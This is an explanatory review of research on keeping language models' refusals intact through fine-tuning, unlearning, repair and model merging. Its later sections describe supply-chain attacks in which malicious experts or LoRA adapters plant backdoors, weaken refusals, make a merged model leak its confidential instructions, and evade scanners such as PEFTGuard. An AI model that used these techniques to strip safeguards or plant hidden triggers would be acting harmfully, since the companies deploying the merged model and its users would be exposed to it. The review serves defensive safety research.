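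Other methods of removing knowledge have done worse. According to *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), models can quickly relearn hazardous knowledge even from a small amount of harmless, unrelated data. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three such methods on a 7-billion-parameter model and found none that withstood fine-tuning attacks. Nearly all of the lost accuracy on hazardous biology came back within 200 steps. The paper's own method, K-FADE, held up best when the new training text came from Wikipedia but was still vulnerable to training on documents related to the removed subject.

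The simulated fine-tuning services include runs with no harmful data (p = 0). In Booster's run on a film-review task, the harmful score was below 2% with or without the defence, so the task weakened refusals too little to show whether hardening protects them.

### Attacking the expert

None of these tests included an attack on the model after the harmless training. TAR's economics experiment ends by testing the model on the hazard questions, so it shows that economics training alone doesn't restore the hazardous knowledge, but not how many steps of harmful training would then restore it.

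The closest experiment is by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. Their defence, GSU, tries to stop a model from learning a forbidden subject in the future. Inside each layer, many numbers pass through a function that is almost flat for strongly negative inputs. The gradient is a product of slopes along the path through the network, so a slope near zero at one point blocks most of the learning signal along that path. GSU works in three steps:

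1. Train a disposable copy of the model on examples of the forbidden subject, and find the units whose inputs rise most.
2. Discard the copy and return to the original weights.
3. Train the model so that forbidden text pushes those units' inputs far below zero, while suppressing forbidden answers and preserving ordinary abilities.

The researchers applied GSU to Qwen3.5-2B, using facts about fictitious authors as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They attacked one copy directly and another after two passes of economics training, then did the same with an undefended model. The figures measure how much forbidden material the researchers could extract from each model after the attack.

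| Model | Attacked directly | Attacked after economics training |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6.87% | 6.50% |
| Protected with GSU | 5.38% | 5.06% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 1.49 | 1.44 |

GSU kept almost all of its advantage after the economics training. The design suits the question because it compares protected and undefended models with and without the intermediate training. But the attack was very weak. In the direct test, the undefended model's score rose only from 6.02% to 6.87%, so there was little learning to prevent. The economics training also didn't produce much of an expert, since the protected model's accuracy on economics questions fell from 66.0% to 64.1%. The researchers ran each sequence once, on one small model, and had chosen GSU's settings using results from the same attack data.

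Two other studies are relevant but do not fill the gap. TAR's training included simulated attacks that start with harmless text and then switch to hazardous text. Two of its test attacks share that name, but according to the paper's appendix, they ran in the opposite order, with hazardous text for the first 40% of the steps and harmless text for the rest. The rescaled models in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* had not learned a new task.

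No published study appears to take a model with hardened refusals, fine-tune it into a working expert and then attack it with harmful data.

Results from direct attacks can't fill this gap, because hardening depends on the exact weights that the developer released. Booster, for example, makes the harmful loss h nearly flat around those weights, θ. If the medical firm's training moves the weights by d, the slope at the new position is approximately

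∇h(θ + d) ≈ ∇h(θ) + H d,

where H describes how the slope changes from place to place. The developer has made the first term small. The second depends on d, which the firm chose without thinking about attacks. The same problem affects SEAM's opposed gradients.

In the earlier invented example, an attacker needed 100 steps to cross the flat stretch around Heron's weights. Medical training might leave Heron in the middle of that stretch, where an attack would still take 100 steps, or near its edge, where it would take ten. It could also move Heron further from the edge and make the attack harder.

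The harm might increase even if the number of steps stayed the same, because a model fine-tuned for chemistry or programming could give a criminal better answers than the general model it came from. Counting refusals wouldn't measure that difference. A proper test would start from expert models that have measurably improved at their tasks, use an attack strong enough to break the undefended expert, and search for the best attack settings for each model separately.

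### Repairing an expert

A firm that finds its expert has become less safe can try to repair it without repeating the training. Djuhera and colleagues propose a method, SafeMERGE, for experts trained with LoRA. The firm trains a second LoRA addition on harmful requests paired with safe answers, which it can reuse for other experts built on the same model. SafeMERGE then checks each layer of the expert. It subtracts the weights of the pretrained base model from those of the aligned model, and treats the difference as the direction of safety training. If the expert's change in a layer, ΔW_f, points too far away from that direction, SafeMERGE replaces it with the mixture

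α ΔW_f + (1 − α) ΔW_s,

where ΔW_s is the safe addition's change in the same layer and α is between 0 and 1. Layers that pass the check stay as they are. The table gives the share of harmful answers on one of the paper's two safety tests.

| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Task accuracy, fine-tuned → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, maths | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 27.4% → 27.0% |
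| Llama 2 7B, biomedical | 5.0% | 12.5% | 8.1% | 72.6% → 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | 78.2% → 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | 11.3% | 23.5% | 9.1% | 78.8% → 79.0% |
| Qwen2 7B, maths | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% | 70.1% → 72.9% |
| Qwen2 7B, biomedical | 18.2% | 26.0% | 8.5% | 79.6% → 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 77.0% → 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, biomedical | 14.2% | 20.2% | 11.1% | 78.8% → 79.5% |

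In six of the eight cases, the repaired expert gave fewer harmful answers than the original aligned model. SafeMERGE evidently adds new safety training as well as recovering the old. But it isn't designed to make refusals hard to remove, so a repaired expert built from Heron could pass the same safety tests as Heron and still have lost Heron's hardening.

*ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) repairs experts that other people have already published, without needing the experts' training data. The method fine-tunes an aligned model of the same architecture on harmful data, then subtracts the resulting weights from the aligned model's weights. The difference is a "safety vector", similar to the task vectors used in model merging. EnchTable shrinks this vector so that it is small compared with the weight change that made the expert, shrinks it further in layers where the two would interfere,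 and adds it to the expert's weights.

The researchers tested three expert models based on Llama 3 8B. The repair reduced the average rate of unsafe answers across four sets of requests from 80.2% to 4.6% for a coding model, from 47.1% to 1.8% for a maths model and from 8.3% to 0.9% for a biomedical model. The rate for Meta's aligned version of Llama 3 8B was 3.0%. A variant of the repair that changes only some of the layers' components reduced the biomedical model's rate to 0.2%, and the model's accuracy on medical questions stayed at about 74%.

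The starting figures may not measure damage from fine-tuning, because the paper allows for experts trained directly from a pretrained base model. Such experts may never have refused harmful requests.

Repair results can also vary between models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, the earlier method from which SafeMERGE takes its layer check. It usually reduced harmful answers, but with Qwen3 8B trained for science questions, the most accurate repaired version gave harmful answers more often than the unrepaired model (9.7% versus 5.7%) and was slightly less accurate at the task.

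All of these methods assume that whoever controls the expert wants it to be safe. Wu and colleagues have service providers and regulators in mind, and SafeMERGE is for practitioners. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) studies another patch on models published on Hugging Face, including some whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. Those makers are unlikely to install the patch, and an attacker can use the unpatched version.

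A company that runs a fine-tuning service is in a better position because it still holds the weights when the customer's training ends. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests that such a provider could reapply its unlearning update after every job, using little compute. Heron's developer can't do that to the medical firm's copy. It can publish a repair and ask the firm to apply it, but people who have already downloaded the medical model will keep the version they have.

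## How does merging expert models affect safety?

The small company that merges three Heron experts downloads their weights and combines them arithmetically, without any training. The merged model may refuse harmful requests as reliably as Heron does, or hardly at all, depending on which models the company combines and in what proportions.

### The arithmetic of merging

In symbols, with θ_base for the weights of the shared base model and θ_expert for those of one expert, the expert's task vector is

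τ = θ_expert − θ_base.

It records how much fine-tuning changed each weight. Merging several experts gives

θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λ_i τ_i.

The coefficient λ_i sets how much of expert i goes into the merge. With a single expert and λ = 1, the formula gives back that expert. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method and tested it on eight image classifiers. Merging them in pairs preserved 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight preserved 91.2%.

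Some accuracy goes missing because experts can pull the same weight in different directions. Two common methods try to limit this interference:

- *TIES* sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, then works out for each weight whether the remaining changes favour an increase or a decrease overall. It averages the changes that go in the winning direction and discards the rest.
- *DARE* deletes a random share of the changes in each task vector and scales up the others to compensate, so if it deletes 90% of them, it multiplies the rest by ten. Developers often apply TIES to what remains, and call the combination DARE-TIES.

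The merging formula is easier to interpret with the terms rearranged. If θ_i stands for the weights of expert i, then

θ_merged = (1 − Σ λ_i) θ_base + Σ λ_i θ_i.

The merged model is a weighted sum of the experts and the base model, where expert i has weight λ_i and the base has weight 1 − Σ λ_i. If the expert weights add up to one, the result is a weighted average of the experts alone. If they add up to less, the base model also contributes, so it matters whether the base has had safety training.

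In an invented example, one number measures how strongly a model refuses harmful requests, and a model needs at least 6 to refuse reliably. Heron scores 10, and its pretrained base model scores 0. A medical expert model scores 9. The programming expert has a safe version that scores 8 and a version without refusals that scores 0.

| Base model | Experts | Each coefficient | Refusal strength of the merge |
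|---|---|---|---|
| Heron (10) | 9 and 8 | 0.3 | 10 − 0.3 − 0.6 = 9.1 |
| Heron (10) | 9 and 0 | 0.3 | 10 − 0.3 − 3.0 = 6.7 |
| Heron (10) | 9 and 0 | 0.5 | 10 − 0.5 − 5.0 = 4.5 |
| Pretrained (0) | 9 and 8 | 0.3 | 0 + 2.7 + 2.4 = 5.1 |

With Heron as the base, merging two safe experts produces a safe model, and the merge can stay safe even with the unsafe expert if the coefficient is low. In the last row, both experts are safe but the merged model isn't, because 40% of it comes from a model that never learned to refuse. Refusals in a real model don't add up this simply, but the example helps explain why experiments on merging disagree.

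### Merges that nobody has sabotaged

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues (2024) found that including one misaligned model in a merge can compromise the safety of the result even when the other models are aligned. They gave the merged models a fixed set of harmful prompts and used Llama Guard to classify the answers. To reduce the risk, they generated safety examples and used them to choose the coefficients for each merge.

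Merging seems to do little harm when every expert is safe. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They fine-tuned each model separately on five harmless datasets covering general instructions, programming and school maths, then merged its five experts in all ten possible pairs. In each model family, the merged models gave harmful answers to no more than 4% of plain harmful requests on average. The experts' rates had also been close to zero before merging.

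This corresponds to the first row of the invented example. The paper calls its starting models "pretrained", but all six had already been safety-trained. The experts were also fine-tuned in only one light pass, which barely reduced their refusals. Djuhera and colleagues' maths expert had lost many more of its refusals, and Zhe's experiment doesn't show what happens when several experts like that are merged.

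In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged each of three aligned models separately with a maths expert and with a published "uncensored" expert, whose maker had removed its refusals. They used four merging methods and five coefficients, which produced 120 merged models. They tested each one on 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models agreed.

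Before merging, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 20% of the requests and Llama 3.1 8B to 17%. Adding the maths expert lowered these rates to as low as 9% for Qwen and 7% for Llama, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of this apparent improvement to how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. Adding the uncensored expert raised the rates steadily as its coefficient grew. Qwen's rate was 26% at a coefficient of 0.2, 46% at 0.6 and 61% at 1.0, and Llama's reached 54%.

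Mistral 7B's rate of harmful answers started at 48%, and merging it with either expert raised the rate to between 51% and 65%. A model whose refusals are already weak may therefore refuse even less after merging with a harmless expert. Harmless experts can also weaken a better-aligned model. Merging Qwen with an expert trained on Alpaca, the general instruction dataset, raised its rate of harmful answers from 20% to 28%. Zhe and colleagues also used Alpaca and found almost no harm, but their test requests were probably easier to refuse.

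The choice of merging method made little difference in this study, at most 3.5 percentage points. But each merge contained only one task vector, so there were no conflicts between experts for TIES to resolve. The result is weak evidence about the company's merge of three experts, where the methods could produce quite different models.

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two experts that had learned different responses to the same kind of prompt. Both came from a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model. One had learned to sort medical prompts into four levels of harmfulness, and the other to refuse harmful prompts written as jailbreaks. All the merges gave the two experts equal weight.

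| Model | Correct harm level | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Harm classifier | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal expert | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Simple average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

If refusal averaged like the number in the invented example, merging the two experts would give a refusal rate of about 44%. The actual rate was 81%, and the merged model almost lost the ability to classify harm. The main reason seems to be the size of the task vectors. The refusal expert was trained on about 29 times as many examples as the other expert, and its task vector was four to five times as long in every layer. When the two task vectors changed a weight in opposite directions, the merged weight moved in the refusal expert's direction 73.5% of the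 time.

Choudhary and colleagues tested this explanation by training a new refusal expert on as few examples as the classifier had. DARE-TIES then produced the opposite result. The merged model refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks, and its classification accuracy rose to 20.0%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. Models merged with the other three methods still lost nearly all their classification ability, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

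These results don't contradict Hammoud's, because the classifier wasn't a misaligned member in the same sense. It refused almost nothing, but it had learned to label prompts rather than carry out harmful requests. The experiment does show that counting safe and unsafe members is not enough to predict a merge's safety, because an expert that changed the base model a lot can overwrite one that changed it a little, whichever one is safe.

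### Checking and repairing a merge

A company can check for unsafe experts before merging them. Ma and colleagues compared each base model with a published copy edited to remove its refusals. From the differences, they identified a small set of directions in the weights that seem to control refusal. They then calculated the share of each expert's task vector that lay along those directions, which was about 99% for the uncensored expert and about 0.1% for the maths expert.

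Removing that part of the uncensored expert's task vector before merging cut Qwen's harmful answers from 46% to 18% without reducing its accuracy at maths. But the uncensored expert was made with the same kind of editing that the researchers had used to find the directions, so a share near 99% is unsurprising. Another uncensored expert, whose refusals had been removed by further training, had a share of only 0.1%. Merging it still raised Qwen's harmful answers from 20% to 47%, and removing that part barely helped. The researchers acknowledge that testing an expert's answers directly is a more sensitive check.

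A merged model that passes a safety test with plain requests may still be easy to jailbreak. Gemma 2 9B merged with the maths expert gave harmful answers to 2% of plain requests, but to 60% when the researchers tried several published jailbreak wordings for each one. The figure for Gemma without the expert was 64%, so the weakness was already there before the merge. Llama's maths merges were much harder to jailbreak than Qwen's, although the two had looked equally safe on plain requests. None of these tests accounts for an expert designed to pass safety checks and become harmful only after merging, like those in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*.

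Merging can also make an expert safer. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025), averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning restored some of the safety lost in fine-tuning, without any new safety data. This amounts to using a coefficient below one, so the aligned base model has a share in the merge. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) instead adds to an expert the weight change from a model's safety training. The resulting medical and financial experts were substantially safer and lost little or none of their expertise. SafeMERGE does something similar, but only in the layers that seem to need it.

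### When the attacker does the merging

An attacker who has downloaded all of a model's weights can also merge it with another model. This requires no harmful data or training if someone has already published a suitable unsafe model, and there are thousands of those. A defence that takes an attacker 1,000 training steps to break may therefore give no protection against merging.

Weight arithmetic can remove safety training because task vectors can be subtracted as well as added. Ilharco and colleagues used subtraction to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They first fine-tuned it on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic text it generated from 4.8% to 57%. Then they subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which lowered its share to 0.8% with little loss of fluency. The same arithmetic applies to any task vector, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language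 Models* (2026) warns that subtracting the change made by safety training can recover an unaligned model.

Subtraction is less precise than this suggests, because a task vector rarely contains only one behaviour. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), plain subtraction failed to make Llama 2 7B less toxic without making it worse at other tasks, because the toxicity vector overlapped with the vectors for unrelated skills. An attacker faces the same difficulty. The difference between an aligned model and its pretrained base includes instruction-following as well as refusals, and subtracting all of it just restores the base model.

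Partly undoing a model's alignment training can affect some abilities far more than others. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged aligned models with their own pretrained versions to reduce the overconfidence common in aligned models. They measured safety with ToxiGen, a test built from hateful statements about minority groups. Moving Gemma 3 12B a tenth of the way back towards its pretrained version cut its safety score from 86.4 to 58.2, while its score for following instructions fell only from 77.1% to 76.2%.

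ToxiGen doesn't measure whether a model refuses to help with a crime, so these figures don't show how many refusals the merged model lost. The scores may also be a crude measure of toxicity. The pretrained Gemma and the three merges closest to it all scored exactly 43.2, probably because they gave the same answer to every item.

### Does the pretrained base model set a floor?

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such merges can weaken safeguards, but argue that they add no new risk when the pretrained base model is already public, because anyone who wants a model without safety training can download that one. They call the base model the "Safety Floor" and conclude that merging it with its aligned version inherently produces a model at least as safe as the base model alone.

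In Hossain and colleagues' tests, harmful fine-tuning made the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of eight-billion-parameter models about equally harmful. It is therefore reasonable to argue that a merged model of the same size and ability doesn't much help a determined attacker who can already fine-tune the pretrained model.

But the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a merged model will be at least as safe as its less safe parent. In Hu's results, all nine Qwen2.5 7B merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, compared with 60.3 for the pretrained model. The merges also scored slightly higher than either parent on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, with Gemma reaching 58.8% compared with 56.2% and 56.4% for its parents. These differences are small and may be noise. The paper's main finding, that merged models can be more accurate than both parents, is a more serious problem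 for the argument. One merge of Gemma 3 27B scored 51.9% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 49.4% for the pretrained model and 47.8% for the aligned one. If merging can improve general knowledge and reasoning, it could improve dangerous abilities too.

The argument also bases safety only on what information the model contains or will output, not on how useful the model is. Pretrained Gemma 3 12B scored 19.4% on instruction following, while the merge that was nine-tenths aligned scored 76.2%. An attacker could close this gap by fine-tuning the pretrained model, but merging makes that unnecessary.

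A merge can also add abilities the base model never had. The claim by Hu and colleagues applies to a model merged with its own earlier version, not to one merged with someone else's chemistry or programming expert. If Heron's developer had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, the pretrained Heron would lack that knowledge, but merging in a biology expert might supply it.

The floor also does not protect people who use a merged model without knowing that it has lost its safeguards. The small company's customers expect the merged Heron to refuse as Heron does, even though an unsafe model was already available elsewhere.

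The argument fails completely if the developer has released only a protected version. If nobody outside the company has ever had the pretrained Heron or an aligned Heron without the hardening, a merge that produced an unprotected Heron would give attackers something new. Attackers would also lack the weights they need to calculate what the safety training changed.

A public pretrained model can help an attacker undo protection as well as provide an alternative to it. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies defences designed to stop people from merging a published expert without permission. These defences rearrange or rescale the expert's weights so that it gives the same answers as before, but its task vector is no longer compatible with those of other experts. They are meant to protect intellectual property, not to preserve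 refusals.

In a test with eight image classifiers, an ordinary merge had an average accuracy of 67.2%. One of the defences reduced this to 5.5%. Guo and colleagues then restored it to 66.4% by using the public pretrained model as a reference to reverse the defence's changes. This worked because fine-tuning had changed the weights so little that the protected expert was still mostly a rearranged version of the pretrained model. As a countermeasure, they propose training the expert so that its weights end up further from the pretrained ones.

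### Merging with a hardened model

None of the studies discussed here tests whether a model hardened with TAR, SEAM, Booster or a similar defence still refuses harmful requests after being merged with an unsafe expert. The defences' results against fine-tuning don't answer this, because most of these methods, including Booster and SEAM, are designed to obstruct an attacker who follows the gradient. Merging instead changes the weights in a single step, along a direction found by training or editing a different copy of the model. In the earlier invented example, fine-tuning took 100 steps to cross Heron's flat stretch, but a merge might cross it in one.

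The hardening might also interfere with the merge. Because it changes the weights, a task vector made from the ordinary Heron may have a different effect on the hardened one, or may only damage it. A model that becomes incoherent after a merge is no use to an attacker. A developer can easily test this by adding the same unsafe expert to a hardened copy and an ordinary copy, then comparing their harmfulness and general ability at several merging coefficients.

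The risk depends on which related models the developer has published. To merge an unsafe expert with Heron, an attacker needs one built from a closely related model, such as Heron's pretrained base or an earlier release without the hardening. If the hardened Heron is the only version available, someone must first remove its refusals by other means, which already produces an unsafe Heron without merging.

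## What can an attacker do by supplying an expert model for others to merge?

In the Heron example, the small company downloads three expert models and merges them itself, and the attacker published one of the three. In a supply-chain attack like this, the attacker tampers with a component, a developer unknowingly builds it into a product, and the product harms its users. The component can be a complete expert model or a LoRA adapter, a small file that holds only the weights LoRA training adds.

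Adapters probably spread more easily than complete models. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRATK* that few people would try a stranger's model when tested ones from well-known developers are available, whereas an adapter is quick to download and try. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and people often merge and deploy them after at most a quick check.

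A supply-chain attacker wants to affect someone else's product, perhaps to embarrass the company, harm its customers or access its data. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested RogueMerge with four aims: to weaken the merged model's refusals, to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger), to make the model obey instructions hidden in the text it processes, and to make it reveal its operator's confidential instructions.

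### What the attacker controls and has to guess

RogueMerge uses one malicious expert. TrojanMerge, the attack in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, uses two experts that become harmful when merged with each other. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) does something similar with sets of two to four adapters.

In LoRATK, the attacker does the merging. They train one adapter with a backdoor, merge it with many useful adapters that other people have published, and upload the results. The victim only has to download one of them.

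| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker must guess | Does the part look safe alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RogueMerge | One expert | The merging method, the coefficients and the other experts | Not in its standard form; yes if the harmful behaviour needs a trigger |
| TrojanMerge | Two coordinated experts | Whether the victim will merge both, in similar and large enough proportions | Only partly |
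| Colluding LoRA | Two to four coordinated adapters | Whether the victim will load the whole set | Yes |
| LoRATK | One backdoor adapter, merged into many useful ones before upload | Which adapters people will download, and whether anyone will use the trigger | Yes, until the trigger appears |

### One malicious expert among five

Zhang and colleagues trained four experts from Llama 3 8B, one each for instruction following, maths, multilingual questions and medicine. They added a fifth expert, trained for safety, to make the attack harder in the refusal test. The attacker supplied the instruction expert.

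They tested the merged models on two groups of harmful requests that the attacker had not trained on. The first resembled the attacker's training data. The second came from other sources and included more elaborate jailbreaks written by users. The table shows how often the merged models complied, averaged over four merging methods.

| Attacker's contribution | Requests like the training data | Requests from other sources |
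|---|---|---|
| None (honest merge) | 2.0% | 27.0% |
| Expert with ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 3.0% | 39.9% |
| Best earlier attack | 18.5% | 53.5% |
| RogueMerge | 77.3% | 68.3% |

According to the paper's summary, RogueMerge raises jailbreaking success from 20% to 80%. Both figures are rounded and apply to the first group. The 20% is the success rate of the best earlier attack, which other researchers designed for backdoors in classifiers. On the second group, RogueMerge beats that attack by only about 15 percentage points. A company that merges models would care more about the comparison with an honest merge, over which RogueMerge raises the success rate by 75 points on the first group and 41 on the second.

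Ordinary harmful fine-tuning had almost no effect on the first group because merging diluted it. RogueMerge avoids this by preparing the expert for many possible merges. It worked with all six merging methods tested, although its success rate on the first group ranged from 54% to 92% depending on the method. In a separate test, increasing the number of merged tasks to five reduced its overall success rate from 88% to 63.8%. The attack also worked when the other experts came from a further-trained version of Llama 3 that the attacker had not prepared for.

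The malicious expert also performed its advertised task well. Its instruction-following score was 221% of the base model's, compared with 226% for a benign expert. A company that chose experts by task performance would have had no reason to reject it.

Those scores suggest that the base was the pretrained version of Llama 3, since an aligned model would already follow instructions well. If so, most of the merged model's refusals came from the experts. The result may not hold for a merge built on an aligned model such as Heron, because the base also contributes refusals.

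RogueMerge planted backdoors that worked almost every time, and it raised the rate at which models revealed their confidential instructions from about 8% to 78%. Obedience to hidden instructions rose less, from 30% to 48% on tasks like the attacker's.

The measured success of attacks can vary as much as that of defences. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) reports that an attacker who uploads a single model can plant a backdoor that works across different models, tasks and merging methods. When Zhang and colleagues tested the attack, the backdoor never worked after merging.

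### Safe parts and an unsafe merge

Components that each pass a safety test can fail it when combined. In the earlier invented example, Heron has a refusal strength of 10 and needs at least 6 to refuse reliably. Suppose two adapters each lower it by 3. Heron scores 7 with either adapter and passes, but it scores 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 with both and fails.

Averaging the two modified models would give 7, which is still safe. TrojanMerge makes even an averaged model unsafe. This is possible because a real model's refusals don't change in proportion to its weights.

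The researchers tested TrojanMerge on a pair of models from each of three families. They measured the share of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench that each model answered harmfully.

| Family | Original models | Merge of the originals | Modified models | Merge of the modified models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1% and 8.1% | 1.9% | 26.3% and 29.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.0% and 1.9% | 3.1% | 23.3% and 3.1% | 81.0% |
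| Mistral | 25.0% and 21.9% | 24.0% | 23.1% and 26.2% | 85.4% |

Merging clearly makes the modified models much more harmful. The paper also claims that they are about as safe as the originals when tested separately, but the table contradicts this for three of the six. Both Llama 2 models and one Llama 3 model went from answering between 1% and 8% of the requests to answering between 23% and 29%. The Mistral models barely changed, but they were already answering more than a fifth. Only the second Llama 3 model would pass a strict test.

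The modified models also lost between 5 and 16 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The paper calls this loss minimal, but a company that compared the modified models with the originals would probably notice it.

The merged models' scores are close to a worst case, because the researchers chose the most harmful merging settings wherever they had not specified any. At a low overall merging strength, the Llama 3 merge gave harmful answers to only 20% of requests. For the merge of two Mistral models, the rate fell from 84.8% with a 60–40 split to 46.9% when one model had 90% of the weight.

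Colluding LoRA is better evidence that individually safe adapters can produce an unsafe model when merged. Ding disguised the two adapters as useful tools, one for imitating Shakespeare's style and one for maths. The table shows the share of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of requests that Ding did not use for training.

| Model | No adapter | Style adapter | Maths adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
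| Gemma 2 2B | 3.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 60.5% |

Each adapter left the model about as safe as before, or safer. MMLU scores changed by little more than a point, even with both adapters. In tests on Llama 3, each adapter improved the model at its advertised task.

Ding also merged each adapter with a non-malicious programming adapter, to check that the harm came from combining the two malicious ones. On Llama 3, the programming adapter alone raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.6% to 16.0%. Merging it with the style adapter gave a rate of 16.4%, and merging it with the maths adapter gave 4.3%. A website that screened the three adapters separately and rejected the one with the most harmful answers would therefore remove the programming adapter and keep the two malicious ones.

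### One backdoor in many adapters

LoRATK's main advantage is that an attacker can train a backdoor once and then combine it with adapters for any number of tasks, without needing the adapters' training data.

Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of backdoor on Llama 3.1 8B. When the trigger appeared, the first kind made the model comply with harmful requests, the second made it insult the user, and the third made it refuse to help. With the version of the attack they recommend, these backdoors worked between 96% and almost 100% of the time, depending on the adapter's task. But for harmful requests, the researchers counted any answer without a refusal as a success, so some of those answers may have been useless.

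The backdoor lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points on commonsense and medical questions. It lowered accuracy on programming problems from 43.7% to 34.0%, a drop that someone comparing the adapter with the original might notice.

The attacker cannot make anyone use the trigger, but a trigger can be an ordinary phrase. Liu and colleagues give the example of an adapter that smears a political candidate whenever a user mentions the candidate's name. The company's customers would activate such a backdoor without knowing it.

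### How realistic are coordinated uploads?

An attack that needs two components works only if the same developer chooses both. Suppose a developer picks one maths adapter and one style adapter at random, each from 20 candidates. An attacker who needs only their maths adapter to be picked has a 5% chance of success, while one who needs both adapters to be picked has a 0.25% chance.

Ding suggests that attackers could improve those odds by presenting the adapters as a matching set or by recommending in the documentation that they be used together. A developer who followed that advice would deliberately combine the adapters, unaware that the combination was harmful. A single adapter would probably do no harm on its own, so the attacker's uploads could build a good reputation in the meantime.

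The merging proportions are another obstacle. The Colluding LoRA results come from adapters at full strength. TrojanMerge needs two experts that together make up most of the merge, and it was tested only on merges of two models. Our company wants to merge three experts, so the honest one would dilute the other two. RogueMerge needs only one expert and worked at merging coefficients of 0.25 to 0.4, which Zhang and colleagues describe as common in practice. It is therefore the more realistic threat to a company that merges several experts. LoRATK is more realistic still for someone who wants a single adapter.

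All four studies are laboratory experiments, so they show what is possible but not how often anyone does it.

### Does it matter whether Heron is hardened?

The company itself adds the attacker's changes when it merges the models, so the main obstacle to the attack is the company's own vetting. The success rates in these studies therefore measure how well a company vets the components and the finished merge, not how hard it is to retrain a protected model.

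Hardening might still hinder the attacker earlier, when they have to train some version of Heron to make the malicious expert. But they can take as long as they like, and RogueMerge's success with mismatched versions suggests that they may be able to start from an older, unhardened Heron. Better vetting by the company does not stop someone from downloading Heron and retraining it in private.

### Testing the merged model

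The company can detect several of these attacks by running a standard safety test on the merged model. TrojanMerge, Colluding LoRA and the standard form of RogueMerge all make the merged model comply with harmful requests that contain no trigger, so testing it with such requests will reveal the same success rate that the attacker is relying on. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. With RogueMerge, the company can also find the problem by testing the expert before merging it.

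A website that hosts 10,000 adapters would have to test about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three. Ding rightly concludes that it can't check every combination, though it could start with the sets that the adapters' publishers recommend. The company only has to test the merge it plans to deploy. If that merge fails, it can find the cause by leaving out one expert at a time, which takes three more merges for three experts.

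Even merges without a malicious expert complied with 27% of the harder requests in Zhang's experiment, so the company needs a baseline for comparison. It could use merges of the same kind built from experts it already trusts.

Triggers defeat this kind of testing. Zhang and colleagues made RogueMerge's harmful behaviour depend on a trigger. Without the trigger, the merged model complied with harmful requests slightly less often than a benign merge did. With it, the attack was only about four percentage points less successful than the version that needed no trigger. In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine both kinds of concealment by using components that look harmless but produce a merged model with a backdoor. They call for security audits throughout the merging process.

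Scanners can look for a backdoor even when its trigger is unknown. Zhang and colleagues tried one called BAIT, which missed both their ordinary backdoor and the triggered version of their jailbreaking attack. The second failure is unsurprising, because BAIT searches for a fixed text that the backdoor makes the model produce, and a jailbroken model's answers vary with the request.

A method called BEAT would be a fairer test. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, it adds each user's input to a harmful request that the model normally refuses, and checks whether the model becomes less likely to refuse, which indicates that the input contains a trigger. BEAT detected triggers almost perfectly in its own evaluation, but it does less well when the trigger is a type of sentence structure instead of a word or phrase.

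### Inspecting and repairing the weights

A company could also look for unusual weights, but this has not worked well against these attacks. RogueMerge's task vectors differed from the other experts' no more than honest ones did. PEFTGuard, a classifier trained to recognize adapters with backdoors, classified both of Ding's adapters as harmless, but its training data contained no attacks of that kind. Li and colleagues report that PEFTGuard was nearly perfect on its own benchmark but detected none of the adapters from a later attack.

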